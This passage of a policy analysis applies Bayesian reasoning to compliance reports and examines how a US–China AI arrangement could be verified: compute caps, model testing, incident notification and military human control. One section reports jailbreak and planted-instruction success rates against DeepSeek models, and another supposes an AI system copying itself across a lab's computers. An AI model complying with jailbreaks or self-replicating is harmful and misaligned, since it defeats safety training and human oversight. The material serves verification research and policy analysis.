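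If a second piece of evidence is independent of the first, the reader multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio as well. Suppose a hostile reporter's accusation has raised the probability of cheating from 20 per cent to 33 per cent, or odds of 0.5. A foreign laboratory then runs a test that is positive for 80 per cent of cheating states and 10 per cent of innocent ones. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8, so it raises the odds to 4 and the probability to 80 per cent. A negative result has a ratio of 20/90 and lowers the probability to 10 per cent, half of what it was before the accusation. Either result changes the odds more than the accusation did, although without the accusation the laboratory might not have known what to test.

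Multiplying the odds by each source's ratio is correct only if the two sources' errors are independent. If a second laboratory analyses the same sample and also gets a positive result, its result can reveal only errors that the first laboratory made in its own analysis, because a contaminated sample would mislead both. If the second laboratory would confirm 95 per cent of correct positives and 80 per cent of false ones, its ratio is about 1.2, and the probability rises from 80 per cent to 83, rather than to the 97 per cent that multiplying by 8 again would give.

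In 2026, American and Norwegian seismologists studied the same recording from Makanchi, so their conclusions were not fully independent evidence. Treating such conclusions as independent produces an error that grows quickly with the number of governments. A reader who counted each of the 29 NATO governments' endorsements of the INF finding as separate evidence, with a modest likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the odds that the finding was correct by more than 500 million. If all 29 had relied on one American briefing, the correct multiplier might be little more than 2.

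Third states face a related choice when they decide whom to consult. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) compares a loyal adviser, who knows less or may only repeat what others know, with a better-informed but more biased one. A leader may do best to drop the loyal adviser so that the informed one stays truthful, but if the informed adviser's bias keeps growing, the leader eventually replaces him. For a small country, the loyal adviser might be a friendly neighbour that gets its intelligence from Washington, so its agreement with Washington adds little.

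Kartik and colleagues show that an extra source can even leave the receiver worse off. When disclosing verifiable information has a downside for senders, they may reveal less because they expect others to reveal it. A government that expects foreign seismologists to publish something may withhold its own evidence. Independent checks are still worth having, but a third state should not assume that the accuser will disclose as much once they exist.

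### When the reporter's motives are unclear

A third state can use the table only if it knows which row applies, and it seldom does. If it thinks the reporter is equally likely to be careful or hostile, it should average the two rows and expect the reporter to accuse 80 per cent of cheats and 25 per cent of innocent states. An accusation then raises the probability of cheating to only 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent if the reporter were known to be careful. A clean finding still lowers the probability to 6 per cent. Doubt about whether the reporter is hostile therefore weakens its accusations as evidence much more than its clean findings.

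Doubt about collusion has the opposite effect. If the reporter is equally likely to be hostile or colluding, a clean finding lowers the probability only to 14 per cent. Colluding reporters publish clean findings about twice as often as hostile ones, so a clean finding should also raise the reader's estimate that the reporter is colluding from 50 to 68 per cent. The result is therefore closer to the 19 per cent for a colluding reporter than to the 4 per cent for a hostile one.

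In extreme cases, an accusation could make a reader think better of the accused. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes conditions in which negative information strengthens a rational voter's good opinion of a candidate. Something similar would happen if a government settled real breaches in private and published mainly the charges it needed as a pretext. It would then be more likely to accuse an innocent state than a guilty one, so the likelihood ratio of its accusations would be below 1. This is unlikely to be true of a whole series of annual reports, but it could be true of a particular speech.

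A hawkish government can also exploit its reputation. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, analyse politicians who know more than voters but whose ideology voters cannot see clearly. Under some conditions, a party gains more support from a policy that is less typical of it, as when hawks make peace. A government known for hostility to a rival could use this effect to sell an agreement by saying that even it has found nothing wrong. If its interests have changed and it now needs the agreement to succeed, outsiders who remember only its old hostility will believe it too easily.

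A change of government is an obvious time to reconsider a reporter's motives, but motives can also change under the same government. Carnegie and Carson describe how the United States concealed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1990 and publicised it afterwards. George H. W. Bush was president both before and after the change. By their account, American officials had come to expect publicity and pressure to work. The threat to Iraq's neighbours was high in both periods, so a neighbour that judged the danger by how much Washington said about it would have noticed it years late.

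One public clue to a reporting government's honesty is whether its country has a free press. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that deception is riskier for democratic mediators because a free press is more likely to discover it. This should make democratic governments' reports somewhat more credible. However, journalists cannot read a classified annex, and the public learned only after the invasion of Iraq that the claims about its weapons were false.

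Anyone can also count how often a government has accused its own partners in past editions. If it never has, its partners may all have behaved well, or it may never accuse a partner whatever they do, so its clean findings about them deserve little weight until other evidence shows which explanation is right. The count also goes out of date when a rival becomes a partner. In the table, a reader who missed such a change would take a clean finding to mean a 4 per cent chance of cheating when the correct figure was 19 per cent.

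## What published judgments could show about a US–China AI arrangement

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI and open a channel for AI incidents, but outsiders knew the terms only from short statements and interviews. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue just before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September. During that visit, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to the channel and further talks. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and planned another meeting in Miami in mid-December.

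### Two accounts of the same meetings

The two governments' accounts of the September summit largely agree. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. China's state news agency, Xinhua, lists the same two commitments in its bulletin *Urgent* (2026). China's foreign ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, in a one-page statement that ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls "light on details".

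In September the two sides differed over what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese bulletin uses "artificial intelligence", as does the foreign ministry's summary of the talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The name hardly matters, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what the other has accepted.

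The White House did not define an "incident" either. Stan notes that before the summit, American negotiators had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. That limit would exclude many incidents, such as a model leaking hospital records. Outsiders do not know whether the final agreement has the same limit.

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions, and AsiaOne quotes him describing it in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that it should not be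 autonomous "for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. If a general ordered an attack and a drone then picked its own targets, the drone would violate a rule about "any military decisions", but arguably not one about launching major operations.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It quotes Xi only as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". China may think that this sentence covers military use, so the omission is not a denial. But when Xi and Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included this in their published accounts.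 A third state can therefore treat the 2024 statement as a joint commitment, but it has only the American account of the broader 2026 understanding.

None of these statements provides for verification, and neither government has announced inspections, data exchanges or a body to judge compliance. Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods would not show either side whether the other uses them. An international inspectorate looks even less likely. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation,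 according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The State Department might not cover these commitments in its compliance report, which deals with arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament. The department could plausibly treat the military understanding as a political commitment and judge China's "adherence" to it, but a hotline for civilian AI accidents would be harder to describe as arms control.

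Pre-release testing, incident notification and human control of military decisions have come up in the talks, and any of them could become a firm obligation. A cap on large training runs has not come up, as far as the public statements show, but it is central to the most detailed draft treaty on the subject.

### A cap on large training runs

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. They measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring those above 10^22. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development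 of AI far more capable than humans. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so their cap would have banned it.

A rival watching from outside would try to work out the size of a run from the equipment:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × time

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. If it achieves half of that in practice and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, about 780 of these chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, using roughly one megawatt. That much equipment could fit inside an ordinary commercial building, where a satellite would probably not detect it.

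Satellites can easily find a 100-megawatt data centre by its cooling equipment and electrical substation. Such a site could hold about 71,000 H100s, enough to reach the cap in about eight hours. But the owner could use the same chips to answer customers' questions, which the cap would allow. American officials could therefore show that China could have broken the cap at a given site, but not that it had. They would be tempted to write that they "cannot rule out" a breach, as they did about Lop Nur.

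Remote monitoring would work better with a higher cap. At 10^27 FLOP, the same data centre would need about 11 months, so only the largest sites could break the cap quickly, and those are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues want a low cap for safety, because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model. They also cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP after three years would produce a model as capable as one that needed 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP at the start. Negotiators would have to choose between a cap that other countries can monitor from space and one low enough to satisfy people worried about superintelligence.

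To check a low cap, Scher and colleagues would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities and, at first, give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. They would look for undeclared chips using sales records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. They hope tamper-resistant features built into chips could later reduce the number of inspections, but they consider remote methods immature. Mauricio Baker and colleagues were somewhat more optimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They identified six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes, but warned that much of the technology had yet to be built or tested.

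Without inspections, the United States could still publish commercial satellite images without revealing anything about its own satellites. It could also publish sales figures for American chips. Bessent has already said that China has placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China may buy under licence. Sales figures would not include smuggled chips or those that China makes itself. The best evidence of a forbidden training run would probably come from an employee or an intercepted message, and publishing it could expose the source.

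A third state could buy similar images and estimate a site's power for itself. For models whose developers release the weights, meaning the internal numbers that training produces, it could also make a rough calculation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × amount of training data

DeepSeek said that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters (weights) for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Scher and colleagues put it at 3 × 10^24. Anyone who downloads the model can check the number of parameters, but they must rely on the company for the amount of data, and a company that reported half the true amount would halve the estimate. When a developer keeps the weights secret, as the leading American companies usually do, outsiders cannot confirm either number.

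### Testing before release

A government can test a rival's model as soon as the public can use it, and the United States already does this. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 sets of tests. Some of these were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

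CAISI found the largest performance gap in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. It also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as handling email. Agents using the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents using the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

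Other researchers also found DeepSeek's models easy to jailbreak, but the contrast with American models is less certain. In January 2025 the American company Cisco and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on the original DeepSeek-R1, which blocked none of them. The same kind of attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time against a large model from the American company Meta, but 26 per cent of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview. Comparing R1 only with o1-preview would therefore exaggerate how specific the weakness was to Chinese models.

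DeepSeek gave a milder account in *Nature* two weeks before the CAISI evaluation. Its researchers rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They acknowledged that jailbreaking could make the model produce dangerous content, and said that a separate risk control system made it considerably safer. Both accounts could be right, because anyone who runs the downloaded model on their own computers does so without that system. The company and the American government agree that the model can be jailbroken, but disagree mainly about what to compare it with.

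CAISI discloses much more than the State Department usually does in its compliance reports. A laboratory in Nairobi could download the same DeepSeek model, repeat the public tests and publish different results, though it could not repeat the private tests. It could also pay to use the American models, but their owners might change or withdraw them.

The evaluation was also part of a commercial contest. CAISI compared the models' prices and downloads, and counted how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying that American AI "dominates". CAISI had an interest in the comparison and chose the American models in it, though this doesn't make the jailbreaking figures wrong. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and again found that the Chinese model trailed the leading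 American ones.

Outside tests could show whether a developer had met its obligation only if the obligation concerned results, for example that a released model must refuse a certain share of dangerous requests. A poor result would not show that a developer had broken a promise to test, because the developer might have tested the model thoroughly, found the weakness and released it anyway. Another developer might skip testing and still release a model that does well. To judge whether testing took place, a rival would need the developer's internal records. If the developer used a new system privately for months before release, the rival would have no model to test during that time.

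China would find it harder to publish an equivalent evaluation of American models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so a Chinese government institute that tested their newest models might have to explain how it got access to them.

### Notification of serious incidents

A government knows which warnings it has received, so it can usually tell when it wasn't warned about a known incident. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company and China sent no warning, American investigators might discover both the break-in and the missing warning. They could publish a good deal about an attack on their own country's computers, but explaining how they traced it to China could help the next attacker avoid detection.

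Incidents that stay inside the other country are much harder to detect. If an AI system in a Chinese laboratory copied itself to other computers there, American officials would probably learn of it only through spying. They would then have to decide whether an accusation was worth the risk to the source. They might also keep quiet so that China continues to share warnings, since a government that expects public criticism for a late warning may stop sending them.

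Outsiders could learn very little from an absence of public complaints. It could mean that there had been no incidents, that each side had reported them promptly, or that neither side was using the channel. The public statements do not clearly oblige either government to use it. Bessent described a direct channel for "alerting each other to serious incidents", while the Chinese bulletin mentions only a "communication channel". Without a definition of "serious" and a deadline for reporting, a government that stayed silent could say that it had broken no promise.

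Third states would have the best evidence about incidents that harmed them. If a Chinese or American model disrupted a port in Singapore, Singapore could investigate and ask the Chinese and US governments whether one had warned the other. It could also compare incidents that companies or journalists had made public with any notifications the two governments acknowledged.

### Human control of military decisions

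The military understanding would be the hardest of the four to check. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look the same as one that does not, because the difference may be a software setting. The software in the American missile launchers in Romania raised a similar problem. Even an inspector who examined a drone's code could not be sure that the army would use the same version in wartime.

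A human can also be involved in a decision without exercising much control over it. An officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes has six seconds for each. The public wording of the understanding does not rule this out, so American officials who saw it in a Chinese exercise could not easily call it a breach.

Each government could study the other's training manuals and exercises, intercept its communications and, after a war, examine captured weapons. A drone that changed targets while its radio link was jammed would be evidence of autonomy, although someone might have approved several targets before launch. Officials could publish manuals and photographs of wreckage fairly safely, but they would probably keep an intercept from a Chinese command post in a classified annex.

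Third states can learn a little from published policy. The US Defense Department requires that its autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a foreign lawyer can see is looser than a promise that humans will take part in every decision. Outsiders would also notice if Washington weakened the policy, but they would not know whether soldiers followed it.

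If the United States reported that China was complying with the rule on human control, a careful reader's estimate of the chance of a breach would hardly change. Suppose the reader starts with a 20 per cent chance that China is breaking the rule, and American intelligence would detect and report one breach in ten. A report of no breach lowers the probability only to about 18 per cent, even if American officials are completely honest.

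| Obligation | What the rival could observe | What it could publish without exposing sources | What a third state could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on large training runs | Large data centres and chip sales, but seldom what the chips are doing | Commercial satellite images and sales figures | The size and approximate power of large sites, and the stated computing behind open models |
| Pre-release testing | How a released model behaves, but not what its developer did beforehand | Test methods and results | Results for any model it can download or pay to use |
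| Incident notification | The warnings it receives and incidents that reach its own networks | Damage at home and the lack of a warning | Incidents on its own territory or already in the press |
| Human control of military decisions | Manuals, exercises and captured weapons, but rarely the software in use | Manuals and photographs of wreckage | Published policy and wreckage from wars |

### What a treaty with inspectors would change

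The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would give Washington and Beijing much better evidence about training runs. The two would be the first members of an Executive Council with authority over a technical body. Every country that joined, including the two powers, would report its large chip clusters to the technical body within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Before anyone started a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing.

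The technical body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China to support their "independent verification efforts". The two powers would also keep using their own satellites and spies. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because the two governments would not trust each other and would probably not rely wholly on an international body. American officials could compare China's declarations with their own intelligence, and a published finding could include much more than the fact that China owns a large data centre.

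Other countries would get less information than the United States and China, because the clause on sharing information about declared runs names only those two. These countries would not strictly be third states, since they would be parties to the treaty and accept its limits. The council could invite selected countries to its discussions and show them sensitive information. The rest would depend mainly on the technical body and on whatever Washington and Beijing published.

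The technical body would give outsiders more assurance than New START did, but it would be less independent than the IAEA, whose board has 35 member states. The Executive Council would appoint the body's director and could dismiss him, and either power could veto the council's decisions. The council would also approve challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites. Its "proactive" decisions would need consensus, so if approving an inspection counts as one, either power could block an inspection of itself.

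This structure would work badly if the two powers colluded. For instance, each might let a favoured company exceed the cap, and the officials with the best evidence of this would then have the least reason to publish it.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They propose reaching the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel could be a modest start, but the September and November statements do not commit either government to anything further.

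### Why the two countries' reports would be unequal

American companies operate in a country with an active press, public building permits and frequent lawsuits. A Chinese official could learn much about a new data centre in Texas from local newspapers, and cite them. An American official studying a Chinese military laboratory would depend more on secret intelligence. Third states could therefore find China's charges against the United States easier to check than American charges against China, even if the American charges rested on better evidence.

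Differences in openness would also distort any count of breaches. Suppose each country had ten serious AI incidents in a year, but eight of the American incidents became public and only two of the Chinese ones. A reader who relied on public evidence would think the American record was four times as bad. American intelligence might find several of the other eight Chinese incidents, but the State Department would probably put some of those in a classified annex. If it published them without evidence, readers who distrusted Washington could dismiss them.

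Third states can, however, examine many of the strongest Chinese models more closely than the leading American ones, because Chinese companies have released the weights. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. But third states can learn little from a model's weights about how the company trained it or how the Chinese army uses it.

The two governments' publishing habits would add to the imbalance. A third state might get a long list of suspected Chinese breaches from Washington and a general complaint about American dominance in AI from Beijing. It could not infer from the difference in length which country had behaved worse.

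American motives are unusually hard to read here. In his interview after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called the military understanding one of the trip's major achievements, which gives the administration a reason to say it is working. But he also said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips just before the summit. The administration therefore has something to gain from reporting either that China is complying or that it is not, so a finding of compliance would reassure third states less than the same finding from a purely hostile rival.

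### What other governments can do

Other governments have shown more interest than the Trump administration in giving international bodies a role in AI. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, while China and many American allies voted in favour. The vote came before the autumn summits, so it was not a judgment on the bilateral talks. The panel assesses research and has no power to inspect data centres or rule on compliance. But many of the governments that would have to rely on American and Chinese reports have already supported a source of information that neither country controls.

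Stan reports that the United States asked the G20, a group of large economies that includes Brazil, India and Indonesia, not to govern AI. If the G20 agrees, its members will lose one forum for questioning the United States and China about their promises.

Some third states will have their own evidence, whatever the two powers decide. Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres outside China, and AsiaOne reports that the new American chip restrictions cover those sites too. A cap on training that ignored rented chips would be easy to evade. The country hosting a data centre can ask the operator who its customers are, how many chips they rent and for how long, and can compare the answers with the electricity bill. With those records, it could test an American accusation about a training run in its territory more thoroughly than almost anything in the State Department's compliance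 reports.

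## Terms that would make national reports more useful to outsiders

When two governments negotiate an agreement, they usually also settle what each may publish about it. In May 1973, the United States and the Soviet Union adopted a strict rule for the Standing Consultative Commission, where their officials discussed compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and other agreements of the early 1970s. The commission's regulations made its meetings private and let it publish its proceedings only "with the express consent of both Commissioners", so either government could keep a complaint secret from everyone else. In new regulations, the Standing Consultative Commission (1997) kept this rule but let the parties publish the texts of their agreements unless they decided otherwise.

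New START was more permissive. Its Article VII let each party publish "data related to its respective strategic offensive arms" and both sides' totals under the three central limits. A party needed the other's agreement to publish anything else it had learned through the treaty. Geographic coordinates, site diagrams and the unique identifiers of individual missiles and bombers "shall not be released to the public unless otherwise agreed".

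The United States and Russia knew far more about each other's weapons than they could disclose. They shared a database of the weapons' numbers, types and locations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), while outsiders could count on little more than totals. The parties did release some of their joint rules. For instance, the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *On the Amount of Telemetric Information on ICBM and SLBM Launches* (2012) sets out how much missile test data each side had to give the other for a launch, but it doesn't show whether Russia handed over that data.

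### Agreed data and a common form

A new agreement could reverse New START's default, so that either party may publish anything in the shared database except categories that both have listed as secret. The list might include coordinates and identifiers but not the number of missiles at each base. A third state with satellites could then compare the declared number with the silos it sees, and neither party could hide an awkward figure by blocking publication.

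Governments that expect their data to be published may exchange less of it. That would leave outsiders worse off, because they depend on the parties' own checks even when they cannot see the results. Publishing the base-by-base figures after a two-year delay would reduce this risk, since old figures can still expose a false declaration but reveal less about current deployments. A right to publish also helps only while the parties keep exchanging data. After Russia stopped sending data in 2023, the United States had no new Russian declarations to publish.

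The two governments could also agree to publish annual reports on the same day, using the same form. Each would answer every question twice, once about its own conduct and once about the other's, choosing from fixed answers such as "in compliance", "concern", "violation", "unable to judge" and "declines to answer". Officials can now leave a subject out of the American report without comment, but on this form they would have to answer or openly decline.

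New START's clause on ambiguous conduct shows why the list of questions should be fixed. If a party's own actions might look suspicious, it had to do something to reassure the other. But according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, this duty applied only when the party itself decided that its actions might cause confusion.

A visible refusal can give away secrets, however. Suppose a government declines to answer in 60 per cent of the cases where it suspects a breach and 20 per cent of the cases where it does not. If its suspicions were always right, a refusal would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a breach from 20 per cent to 43. The suspected government can make the same calculation and start looking for the leak. To protect its source, the reporting government could also decline to answer in half the cases where it suspects nothing,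 but then a refusal would raise the estimate only to 23 per cent. The form would also do little to stop two friendly governments from clearing each other on every item.

### Confidence, evidence and briefings

Each finding could carry two marks, one for how probable the government thinks a breach is and one for how much evidence it has published. The marks need to be separate because a government may be nearly certain of something it cannot discuss, as American officials may be about North Korea's biological weapons. US intelligence agencies already have a standard scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, but the grades in the State Department's compliance report do not correspond to it. If the department had to use the scale, it would have to indicate whether "cannot rule out" a Chinese nuclear test meant a probability of 5 per cent or 40. It could also add a line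 explaining any change since the previous edition, which would take almost no effort.

Publishing such a figure would be more awkward for intelligence officers than for diplomats, because a cheating government would learn from a low figure that its concealment is working. A more basic difficulty is that the reporting government rates its own judgements. American intelligence agencies were wrong when they expressed "high confidence" in October 2002 that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes.

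Stated probabilities at least let outsiders check whether a government is right as often as it claims. Suppose a government says it is 90 per cent sure of each of ten findings, and all ten are later settled. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, it has a 74 per cent chance of getting at least nine right. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, the chance is about 5 per cent. Ten findings would therefore be a fair test, but a third state might wait decades for ten to be settled, and those that were might not be typical.

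Confidential briefings could reach some readers sooner. The United States used them to persuade its NATO allies about the Russian 9M729 missile, but it chose who received them. An agreement could instead specify the recipients in advance. Each party might name two third states, and those four might choose a fifth. Officials from all five would see the evidence for any finding of violation and hear the accused government's reply. They would then publish a short statement on whether the evidence supported the finding and whether they had evidence of their own. If a country nominated by China endorsed an American finding against China, other third states, such as Brazil, would have good reason to pay attention.

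For the same reason, the United States might refuse to show that country anything important. An official who worries about exposing an informant to allies will worry much more about exposing him to a government that the accused picked. The members of the chemical weapons treaty have a standing commission for confidentiality disputes and revised its procedures in the OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022). A similar body could investigate a leak but could not make a source safe again. Briefings would probably work best for inspection records and satellite pictures, and worst for the human sources and intercepts on which the hardest cases depend.

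### Instruments at former test sites

Data from a body that neither party controls would help outsiders most, since they would not have to trust the accuser's selection of evidence. Such a body, the CTBTO, already exists for nuclear testing, and its network had 301 of 321 planned monitoring stations installed by June 2025 (CTBTO, 2025). Completing the network would not settle most arguments over very small explosions, because distance would remain a problem. Even the station that recorded the disputed event of June 2020 was hundreds of miles from Lop Nur.

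Seismic stations close to the former test sites would record stronger signals, and a ring of them could help analysts distinguish explosions from earthquakes more reliably. China would have to consent to stations that close to Lop Nur, and according to Christopher Yeaw it has so far refused.

The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) proposes voluntary monitoring at former test sites, with help from independent scientists or the CTBTO. The monitoring would probably use standard neutron detectors. A detector near an experiment could show whether the chain reaction died out, as in a subcritical experiment, or sustained itself.

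Inspectors might also be able to check an experiment afterwards. Scientists often contain very small experiments in a sealed vessel. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) describes how gamma rays from the debris inside, together with radioactivity that the neutrons create in the vessel's wall, can indicate the yield and whether the experiment stayed subcritical. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) examines whether detecting neutrinos, which pass easily through rock, could show that a chemical explosion or a subcritical experiment at a former test site had no nuclear yield, and considers how close to the blast a detector could practically stand.

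Non-governmental experts suggested confidence-building measures at the sites as early as 2005, but some states dismissed the idea as premature, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, proposed that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. Her plan would mainly have reassured those three governments, because other states would still have had to trust what the participants reported. Third states would get more assurance if the CTBTO ran the detectors and published the results.

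A neutron detector covers only the experiment the host has declared, and a government that wanted to cheat could use another tunnel. Nearby seismic stations would make that riskier, but the government could move to another part of the country. Host governments would also worry that the readings might reveal something about their warheads, so they would probably insist on equipment that shows only whether a chain reaction sustained itself.

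The great powers also have some control over the CTBTO. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the CTBTO's monitoring. Members' contributions follow the UN scale, which makes the United States and China the largest payers. Host countries operate many of the stations, including the Chinese ones whose data stopped for a time.

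The organisation is at least preparing for the inspections it cannot yet carry out. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia, according to *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), a November interview with the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told TASS in February that the United States should take any credible evidence of secret tests to the treaty's governing body. This would not require the treaty to enter into force. Other governments' experts could then question American officials directly, which they cannot do with a speech or an annual report.

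### Why governments believe the IAEA

Published judgments can be widely trusted even when little of the evidence is public, as the IAEA's are. Each year the agency issues conclusions on the countries where it applies safeguards, but it releases few of the underlying measurements, partly because it has promised to protect industrial secrets. Most of these conclusions would count as bare judgments on the disclosure scale.

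Governments rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency's findings because the inspected countries have accepted its right to inspect, and its staff can visit nuclear plants, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. A rival's intelligence service lacks this access and may gain from an accusation. The agency also words its conclusions to match what it was able to see. It may conclude that all nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful use if the Additional Protocol is in force there. If the country has accepted only the basic safeguards agreement, the conclusion normally covers only the material it declared.

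Even good procedures fail when inspectors have too little access. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing missing, while Iraq pursued a weapons programme elsewhere. Their conclusions were accurate about what they had examined, but a neighbour that applied them to the whole country was badly misled.

A rival government can copy some of this procedure. It can answer the same questions every year, limit its conclusions to what it could observe, publish the accused government's reply, and mark sentences that its own intelligence agencies dispute. Suppose these rules cut the share of innocent states that a hostile government accused from 45 per cent to 20 per cent, while it still accused 90 per cent of cheating states. If the probability of cheating was 20 per cent before an accusation, the accusation would then raise it to 53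 per cent instead of 33 per cent.

Procedural rules would reassure outsiders only if they knew the rules had worked, and a rival state would be applying them to itself in private. The IAEA can rely on procedure instead of disclosing its evidence because many governments oversee it and its inspectors do not answer to the accusing state. Although procedural rules can make a rival's report harder to slant, readers still could not tell from them whether the undisclosed evidence is sound.

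### A sample entry on a training-run cap

Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban AI training runs above 10^27 operations and to publish paired reports. China declares a new 100-megawatt data centre that opened on 1 October and has 71,000 H100 chips. The entry below is invented.

| Question on the form | American report on China | China's report on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at the site and opening date | 71,000 H100s, 1 October | 71,000 H100s, 1 October |
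| Largest run possible there by 31 December | 2.8 × 10^26 operations | 2.8 × 10^26 operations |
| Did the site alone break the cap? | In compliance | In compliance |
| Did it join other sites in a run above the cap? | Compliance concern | Declines to answer |
| Probability of a breach | Likely (55 to 80 per cent) | None given |
| Published evidence | Commercial satellite images of the site, but a bare judgment about the joint run | The declaration |
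| Change since last year | New site | New site |

A university in Nairobi could check much of this entry, whereas a bare "cannot rule out" would give it nothing to check. Running at half their peak speed for 92 days, the chips could have carried out about 2.8 × 10^26 operations, or 28 per cent of the cap. Satellite images would show roughly when the cooling equipment appeared, and the electricity supply would limit how many chips the site could run. The university could conclude, without trusting either government, that this site alone could not have broken the cap.

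Four such sites working together could have, or two if China had understated the speed of its chips by half. The dispute therefore depends on the type of chip and whether the sites trained one model jointly, and satellite images can't show either. China might have refused to answer to hide a breach or to protect a company's plans, but everyone could see that it had refused.

A neutral body could put meters on the data lines between large sites to help outsiders judge whether the sites are training a model together. The meters would record the volume of traffic but not its contents. Training one model across several sites normally requires a lot of traffic, so a low volume would be evidence against it. This evidence might weaken with time, because researchers have developed training methods that need much less communication.

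The two governments would also fill in the same form for American sites. Each would have to decide how much to say about its own companies before seeing what the other had written.

### Publicity and quiet repair

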